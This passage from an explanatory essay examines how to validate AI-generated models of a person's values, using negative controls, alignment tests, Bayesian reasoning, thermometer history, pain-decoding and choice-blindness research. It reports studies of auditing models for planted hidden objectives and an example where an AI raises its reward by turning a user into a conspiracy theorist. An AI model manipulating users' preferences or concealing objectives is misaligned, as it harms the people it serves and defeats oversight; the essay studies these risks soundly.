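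The usual negative control for a value decoder is to shuffle the labels, so that the scan Ana produced while looking at a theatre ticket is paired with her bid for a toaster. A decoder trained on shuffled data should do no better than chance on new scans. The developer can also shuffle many times to see how high a score chance alone can produce. If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as well as the real data, the probability of getting such a score by chance is about (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%.

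A good result here means only that the scans carry some information about the labels. Suppose the photographs of Ana's office mostly came late in the session, when she was sleepy. A decoder could identify the office from signs of sleepiness in her scans, and it would still beat the shuffled versions, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and her sleepiness.

The developer should also test the whole pipeline on a subject with no values. She could use scans of a water-filled test object and a log of evening choices made by coin flip. The pipeline should then report no finding. This would be a good test of the reporting step in particular, since a language model instructed to describe someone's values may well describe some even when there are none.

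*Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no auditing questions to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B with nothing planted in it. The model falsely confessed on four, including by affirming that it had a hidden objective. An investigator who had tried those questions only on a model with a planted objective would have counted the same answers as successes.

### A driver's test for values

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) considers a later stage, when the developer has a value model and wants to know whether an AI acts on it. The researchers' solution, which they compare to a driver's test, is a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot and that only robots with the right values would pass.

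Let $R$ be the person's reward function and $\pi'$ the robot's policy. The robot is aligned to within $\varepsilon$ if, in every situation $s$,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \leq \varepsilon$$

where $V^*_R$ is the most reward that the person could expect from that point on, and $V^{\pi'}_R$ is what she can expect from the robot.

In one example, a robot has to cross an island. The person gives it 50 points for reaching the goal, takes away 1 for each square of land, and takes away 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to test the robot. The first is whether it would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and the second is whether it would rather cross land than water. Any robot that answers both correctly, and acts consistently on its own reward function, will behave well everywhere on the island.

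The same approach would work with Ana's fitted exchange rate between standing and time with her children, which is one and a half hours per step. The developer could ask an AI to choose between a step up in standing and one hour, then between a step and two hours. If it chooses the step the first time and the two hours the second, its exchange rate is between one and two hours per step, a range that includes the fitted rate.

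Brown and colleagues prove that this testing can be even more efficient. If a tester can build her own test environments and see everything the robot would do in them, she needs only two to check its alignment in infinitely many others. But the proof requires her to know $R$, and most of their results also require the reward function to be a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot both recognise. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, she can never establish exact alignment.

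They also consider people who can't write down their reward function but can say which of two outcomes they prefer. An algorithm estimates the function from their answers and then generates the test. With a simulated person, who did have a reward function, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy reached 72%.

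In both versions, Brown and colleagues assume that the person has a reward function that "provides the ground truth". If Ana's developer takes this function from the pipeline, an AI can get a perfect score while sharing every error in the report. If the developer takes it from Ana's answers, an AI that acts on the report will fail because Ana disagrees with the report, which was already known. The test is useful for checking that an AI does what a value model implies, once there is some other reason to trust the model.

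### Whether it is enough to check the scientist

The software tester who first raised the problem of validation also thought people might not need to verify what an AI concludes about human values, as long as they can verify that it is a good scientist and spot-check its work.

A method of inference applies to many questions, so success on the ones with known answers is some evidence about the rest. People trust the estimate of the temperature at the sun's centre, which nobody has measured directly, because the same physics gives right answers where they can check it. Good inference may also be much easier to describe than human values, and someone might be able to prove that a simple enough program meets the description. An AI that inferred well could design a better scanner, run its own experiments with planted values and negative controls, and look for faults that its developers had missed.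 Most importantly, like a good scientist, it would report when the evidence doesn't settle a question.

Each spot-check needs a case with a known answer. Suppose the developer checks 100 of the AI's conclusions, chosen at random, and finds no errors. She can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3%, because with a higher rate she would probably have found at least one. This holds only for the kind of conclusion she sampled. She can check what the AI infers about tokens, simulated people and chatbots with planted objectives, but she can't look up the answers for a random sample of its conclusions about what real people value. Physicists face the same gap in principle when they apply results from Earth to the sun, but they have a well-tested theory that explains why hydrogen should behave the same way in both places. No comparable theory connects a price for tokens with Ana's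 regard for status.

Being good at science is also not enough to identify Ana's values, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem even a perfect scientist would have to get its assumptions about what counts as a mistake from people. But this limit suggests a spot-check. The developer could simulate one Ana who can't refuse her manager and another who stays because she loves his approval, then give the AI a log that either could have produced. The correct answer is that the log isn't enough to tell which Ana produced it, and the developer knows this without knowing anything about the real Ana. The system that told Ana she values status above her children might well have failed this check.

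Whether current AI systems are good scientists is a separate question, and there is little evidence on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. It had six days for each question and 3,000 dollars to spend on running the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

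The AI agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was poor. They started with reasonable ideas, often close to the original authors' own, but dropped them after tests on small or hand-picked datasets and then presented the negative results as findings. One reviewer said that concluding no such signal exists because a few had failed was "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept going in the same direction. An agent that worked this way on Ana might try one measure of her regard for her children, find nothing, and report that she has little regard for them.

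In other respects the agents behaved fairly well. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the data went against them. One checked the statistics behind a surprising reversal and found an error. So a developer might be able to trust these agents to report their work honestly before she could trust them to interpret the results.

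This study covered two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on a repeat of one task, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. They also point out that AI agents have beaten experts at narrower research tasks, where a program can score each attempt. Nobody has a program that can score inferences about a person's values. AuditBench is probably the closest thing to a direct test. In it, an AI investigator looked for another system's planted values and, with its best tool and ten guesses, missed them in 42% of runs. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might miss fewer.

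Spot-checks on research also take more work than the name implies. The original authors could judge the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary reviewers are much less dependable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Using AI reviewers would be cheaper, and in this study they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft through about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. They could find out by giving it a good one. Similarly, Ana's developer could put some paid volunteers among her real subjects, without telling the AI which they were, and see whether it gets their values right.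 She would have to disguise the tokens as something people might plausibly care about, or the AI could tell which subjects were the volunteers.

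## When the person rejects the model's answer

Suppose the pipeline has passed its tests on simulated people and paid volunteers, but it still reports that Ana values status above time with her children, and she still denies it. The developer again faces the software tester's question of whether the result is an insight or a bug. The developer can at least work out how much her denial should count and what other evidence to look for.

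### How much a denial is worth

Say the earlier tests have left the developer 60% confident in the report. The claim about status is unflattering, so many mothers would deny it even if it were true. Suppose 70% would deny it if it were true and 95% if it were false. After Ana's denial, the probability that the report is right is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.95} \approx 0.53$$

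The denial has lowered the developer's confidence only from 60% to 53%. If the system had reported that Ana prefers tea to coffee, she would have little reason to fool herself. Perhaps 5% of people would deny a true report of that kind and 95% would deny a false one, in which case the same denial would lower the developer's confidence from 60% to 7%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a denial should count more against some reports than others.

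A denial can also count in favour of a report, if people protest most when someone has found them out. But the developer can't treat both denial and agreement as confirmation. With $H$ for "the report is right" and $D$ for "Ana denies it",

$$P(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P(D) + P(H \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)$$

The developer's confidence before she asks is therefore an average of what it would be after each possible response. If a denial would raise her confidence, agreement would have to lower it. A developer who expects to become more confident whichever way Ana responds has made a mistake, and should decide what each response would mean before she shows Ana the report.

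### What each explanation predicts

"Ana has a value that she doesn't recognise" and "the pipeline has a fault" lead to different expectations about what happens next.

| Evidence | If Ana has a value she doesn't recognise | If a fault produced the report |
|---|---|---|
| Later choices | She keeps choosing work that brings recognition when nobody is pressing her | She chooses work only in the conditions that misled the system, such as when her manager asks |
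| Reasons | Messages she wrote before the report mention titles and praise more often than she remembers | Those messages mention things missing from the log, such as a fear of saying no |
| New evidence | After reading her own log, she changes some predictions about herself, and the new ones come true | She points out a fact the system lacked, and adding it removes the finding |
| A second analysis | Separate software and new scans give the same finding | The finding changes with the decoder, the training labels or the choice rule |

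None of these observations is decisive alone. A second analysis can contain the same error as the first, and Ana may find it hard to refuse anyone, not just her manager. Both explanations can also be partly true, since a faulty pipeline may reach a correct conclusion by luck.

The developer can make the test of later choices stricter by comparing the model's predictions with Ana's own. The developer looks for 20 upcoming decisions, each between two options, where Ana predicts that she will choose one and the model predicts the other. The developer hides the model's predictions from Ana, because she might otherwise change her behaviour to prove the model wrong. If Ana and the model were equally good at predicting her choices, the model would be right on 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time.

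If the model predicted Ana's actions better than she did, that would be good evidence that she misjudges what she will do. It wouldn't show that she values status, since the reversed value model makes the same predictions. If the model did clearly worse than Ana, that would be more damaging to the report, because a system that is supposed to know what drives her better than she does should predict her actions at least as well as she does.

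### How the thermometer came to overrule the hand

The history of the thermometer shows that an instrument can become more accurate than the judgments people used to calibrate it. The first people to build devices that responded to heat could check them only against their own sensations. Now, if a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one and a thermometer gives the same reading for both, we trust the thermometer.

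In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, studied how this happened. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, an essay on Chang's book, Granados Mateo asks what scientists had to stabilise before anyone could put a number on how hot something is.

People gained some trust in early thermometers because the readings matched sensation in obvious cases, rising near a fire and falling in snow. Thermometers could then reveal mistakes in sensation. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading, and people have a reason to accept it even if they generally trust their senses, because here their senses contradict each other.

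Assigning numbers was harder. Makers could mark 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, then divide the distance between them equally. But thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives these figures from Chang:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
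| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding out which liquid expands evenly as it warms would require a thermometer already known to be accurate. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. A value decoder has the same problem, because establishing how brain activity rises with value requires already knowing the values.

In Chang's account, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s without assuming how any substance expands. He checked whether thermometers of one type still agreed when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. Agreement couldn't prove that air thermometers were right, but disagreement could rule out other types. Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start from an imperfect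 standard, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first against the second.

This is a good reason not to reject value models just because they were calibrated on self-reports. But the process depended on conditions that only partly hold for values.

| What helped with temperature | Does it hold for values? |
|---|---|
| The instrument agreed with sensation in obvious cases | Mostly. Any reasonable value model will put the children's safety above a job title |
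| Ice and boiling water gave nearly the same temperature to everyone | No. Payment for tokens comes closest, but it fixes only small monetary values |
| Some instruments agreed even when their makers varied the design | Not so far. Different ways of measuring risk preference barely correlate |
| People could see for themselves where sensation went wrong | Sometimes |
| Measuring a temperature hardly changed it | Doubtful, since telling people about their values may change them |

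Agreement in obvious cases proves little, as the thermometers also show. All three read the same at 0 and 100 because their makers calibrated them at those points, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads 26. Similarly, a decoder and a questionnaire might agree about children's safety but differ about every choice that Ana finds hard.

The fourth condition is the most promising. Suppose Ana says she would refuse a promotion that took five hours a week from her children, but accepts an identical one when the developer describes the five hours as "leadership time". Those answers conflict. If the system can show her several such conflicts, and its account of her values explains them, she has a reason to doubt her rejection of that account even if she doesn't trust the system.

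### Why doctors still ask patients about pain

Pain resembles values more than temperature does, because only the person in pain feels it and researchers train pain decoders on what people report. *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013) presents a decoder that works well enough to raise the question of whether its output should override those reports.

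Wager and colleagues applied heat to the forearms of 114 healthy people across four studies. In the first, 20 people rated the heat on a 9-point scale, and the researchers used software to find a pattern of brain activity, or "signature", that predicted the ratings. For people whose data hadn't been used in training, the predictions were off by about one point on average and had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ratings. In the second study, with 33 new people and a different scanner, the signature separated painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity, meaning it missed 7% of the painful conditions and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers compared two scans from the same person, it identified the more painful condition every time.

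The signature responded to more than heat. It predicted how much pain people reported even after Wager and colleagues accounted for temperature, and its response fell when they gave people the opioid remifentanil. But it was less specific in the third study, whose 40 participants had recently been through a breakup. When they looked at a photograph of their ex-partner, the signature exceeded the threshold for physical pain in 27% of them. Comparing scans from the same person again worked better, distinguishing the heat from the photograph with 95% accuracy.

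In 2017 a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain concluded that brain measures should supplement people's reports of chronic pain, not replace them (Davis, Flor and colleagues, *Brain imaging tests for chronic pain*). A US state court had admitted fMRI evidence of a person's pain in 2015, but the task force advised against using scans as a "pain lie detector", whether to support or challenge someone's claim to be in pain.

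The association defines pain as an unpleasant experience, and a person's nerves can respond to injury without the person feeling pain, for instance under anaesthesia. Davis and colleagues therefore regard introspection and honest reporting as the only definitive way to identify pain, with scans as a proxy. They also point to empirical problems with scans. The brain regions that respond to pain also respond to other things, people differ greatly, and laboratory results from brief heat may not apply to someone with years of back pain.

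Later research gives little reason to reverse the advice:

- Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, developed a second signature that predicted pain beyond what the incoming signals from the body explained.
- Zhang, Gewandter and Geha (2022), in *Brain Imaging Biomarkers for Chronic Pain*, wrote that chronic pain still had no quantitative diagnostic tool, though they argued that this was about to change.
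- *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that earlier signatures could not predict people's facial expressions of pain, and proposed a separate signature for those.

The last finding suggests that "pain" may refer to several measurable things, as "what Ana values" does. Scans may still be useful when there is no self-report to overrule. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* applies them to babies, who can't say whether something hurts.

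The argument about what pain is supports Ana's account of herself less than it supports a patient's report of pain. A person who sincerely reports pain is very unlikely to be wrong, because being in pain consists largely of feeling it. Ana could be sincere and still be wrong about why she stays late, since that is a question about causes. But the empirical argument applies more strongly to her, because Wager and colleagues could set and vary the temperature of the heat, while the developer has no such control over Ana's regard for status.

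### Why agreement is weak evidence too

Suppose Ana thinks about the report for a week and then says it was right after all. Her agreement doesn't prove that it was, because people can accept a false account of themselves and give reasons for it.

In 2005 Johansson and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their "choice" with features that only the rejected face had.

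This effect is called choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that researchers have also found it in consumer choices, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. People's explanations don't reveal the error either. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of features such as certainty and emotionality found no significant difference between the reasons people gave for real choices and for swapped ones.

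In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the task with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more on swapped trials, whether or not the person reported anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to mention it, perhaps because they think they pressed the wrong key or don't want to challenge the experimenter.

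Given their results, we can't safely assume that a person who doesn't mention a swap failed to notice it. But some of their comparisons had few participants, and a person's pupils might respond to a swap the person isn't aware of. A thesis by Vogel also reports that choice blindness can occur without deception. Both interpretations lead to the same advice for Ana's developer. Whether Ana fails to notice that the report is wrong or is too polite to object, neither her acceptance nor her reasons for it show that the report is right.

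A brain scanner may make people even more accepting. For *Empirical neuroenchantment*, Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014) built a fake scanner from discarded medical parts and the dome of an old hair dryer. They told 58 students that it could read minds, and asked each of them to think of a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country. The students wrote these down and hid the paper in a pocket. The experimenter learned the answers with a magician's technique, and a computer displayed them as if the machine had decoded them.

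Overall, 76% of the students believed in the machine, including about 65% of the 26 taking an advanced course on the limits of brain imaging. Their professor had repeatedly told them that mind-reading was impossible and had performed mind-reading tricks in class. After seeing their own answers on the screen, students became more confident that the machine could decode more complex thoughts.

They weren't entirely unreasonable. As Ali and colleagues acknowledge, the students were in a university laboratory with people who seemed to be experts, and the machine appeared to work. The study can't separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of the setting. But Ana would also be in a laboratory, and if a real decoder had correctly predicted her bids on snacks, she might believe it was right about her children.

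In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic* (2022), Olson, Cyr and their colleagues came closer to her situation, because their fake machine told people about their attitudes. They convinced 59 people that the machine could infer their preferences and detect their errors. It then told each person, at random, that their brain had a positive or a negative attitude towards charity. About 80% in both groups offered explanations for this attitude. Their stated attitudes shifted in the direction of the feedback, but their donations did not. According to passages from the study quoted in *People Thought an AI Was Brilliantly Analyzing Their Personalities* (2023), no participant voiced any suspicion of the machine's abilities.

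Finding reasons for a report isn't quite the same as agreeing with it. But if people are 80% likely to find reasons for a report whether it is true or false, the developer who was 60% confident should still be 60% confident after hearing Ana's reasons. The donations suggest it would be better to check whether Ana's behaviour fits the report, not just whether her new description of herself does.

### A blind comparison

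The developer can still use Ana's judgment by hiding which value model is hers. Ana reads her own model and another person's, and picks the one that describes her better. The machine's name can't sway her choice, because the same machine produced both models. Vague statements that suit almost everyone can't sway it either, because they make both models seem equally accurate.

Ana might recognise her own report from details such as her job, so the other person should also be a senior engineer with young children. Flattery is harder to deal with. If Ana's report puts status first and the other report puts children first, she may choose the other report because she wants it to be true.

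The developer can cancel out this preference by giving the same two reports to Ana and the other person, Beth. If both choose the flattering report, one is right and the other wrong, so together they get one out of two, the same as guessing would give on average. They can score two or zero only by choosing different reports.

Suppose 20 such pairs take part:

| What the two people do | Pairs | Correct choices |
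|---|---|---|
| Both choose the same report | 8 | 8 of 16 |
| Each chooses her own | 10 | 20 of 20 |
| Each chooses the other's | 2 | 0 of 4 |

Overall, 28 of the 40 choices are correct. We can't learn anything from the first eight pairs, because a shared taste for one report could explain their choices. If the reports contained nothing personal that people could recognise, each of the other 12 pairs would be as likely to get both choices wrong as both right. The chance of 10 or more of those pairs getting both right would be about 2%.

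The developer should count the choices and ignore the reasons, since people in the choice blindness experiments gave equally good reasons for faces they had rejected. She should also run the test before anyone learns which report is theirs.

If the pipeline passes, people can recognise something particular to themselves in its reports. That would be better evidence than 40 people each agreeing with a report they knew was their own. But it wouldn't confirm the disputed claim about Ana, because people can't recognise a value they can't see in themselves. The developer could also give the two reports to someone who knows both Ana and Beth well. A close colleague would have less reason to prefer the more flattering one, although she may know only how they behave at work.

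### When measuring a value changes it

The shift in people's attitudes towards charity points to another problem, which is that a false report can become more accurate because the person has read it. If Ana reads that she is ambitious and comes to believe it, she may apply for more promotions, and next year's log will then support the report.

The kind of decoder a developer would use to detect people's preferences can also help change them, even when people don't know what is happening. Brown University (2016) describes an experiment in which people tried to enlarge a disk on a screen while looking at neutral faces. In one group, the disk grew when people's brain activity came closer to a pattern that a decoder associated with positive feelings. In another group, the pattern was one associated with negative feelings. Afterwards, people's ratings of the faces had changed by small but significant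 amounts.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when an AI optimises for preferences that it can influence. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first showing scores −100. After that he likes them, and each further showing scores 100. If the AI tries to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment, its objective is

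$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is what the AI does, and $\theta_t$ is Bob's state of mind at step $t$, including his preferences and beliefs. Because $\theta_t$ changes over time, the AI can raise its score by changing Bob. Over ten steps, it scores −100 + 900 = 800 by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, but those steps are worth −1,000 by his original preferences.

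Keeping the original preferences as the standard has its own problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI first learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even though he would have come to question them.

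Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change. Each objective either encourages some influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal action. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the story about Bob involved a course of study that he came to value, the same numbers might describe influence we would welcome. The researchers take some comfort in how people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

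The greatest danger for Ana is a pipeline that developers tune to make people agree with its reports, because it could score well by producing reports that people come to accept, whether or not they were true beforehand. The developer should therefore record Ana's choices and her own account before showing her anything, and judge the report mainly against those records. Asking for her opinion first may not protect her. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), supposed AI assessments affected how people chose between patients, and asking people first whether they agreed with the assessment changed the effect only slightly, and only under some conditions.

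With more participants, the developer could measure the influence. She could give half of them their own report and the other half a stranger's, then record how far each group moved towards what it had read. If people moved equally far towards a stranger's report, Ana's later agreement would show only that reports are persuasive. The developer would have to tell everyone afterwards whose report they had read, and this might not undo the change.

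### Who has the final say

On one view, Ana's word should settle the matter. A person's values are partly what she commits to, so when Ana says that her children come first, she may be deciding how to live as well as describing herself. A scan of her existing motives can't show that this decision is false. She also bears the consequences if the system is wrong. And if an AI could dismiss every objection as self-deception, nobody could correct it when it had a bug.

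On the opposing view, Ana's denial is one more measurement that can be wrong. People sometimes learn from friends that they are jealous or ambitious, and later agree for good reasons. Ana may also misremember her choices or flatter herself. Always accepting her account would defeat the purpose of the scans.

Each side is right about a different meaning of "what Ana values". Her word settles what she says she values, but not what drives her choices. On that question, the model's answer could reasonably outweigh her denial if its sealed predictions kept proving correct. It is harder to determine what she would endorse after informed reflection. Her denial counts for more if she has studied the evidence and still rejects the report, but she could change her mind again.

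Even if the person has the final say, it is unclear which version of her should have it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. An AI that could motivate him to write would have to choose between what he wants now and what he would want as a poet.

Whether the report is true is also a different question from whether an AI should act on it. Suppose that acting on a false report would cost Ana 10 points, while ignoring a true one would cost her 2. If $p$ is the probability that the report is right, acting on it against her wishes has the lower expected cost only when

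$$10(1 - p) < 2p$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 83%. At 53%, the AI should do what she asks. Even at 90%, the calculation leaves out the harm of taking a decision about someone's family away from her, and many people would object to that however good the evidence was.

Ana could also agree that the report describes her accurately and still refuse to let an AI act on it. She might decide that a desire for recognition has been keeping her at the office, and ask for help going home at five.
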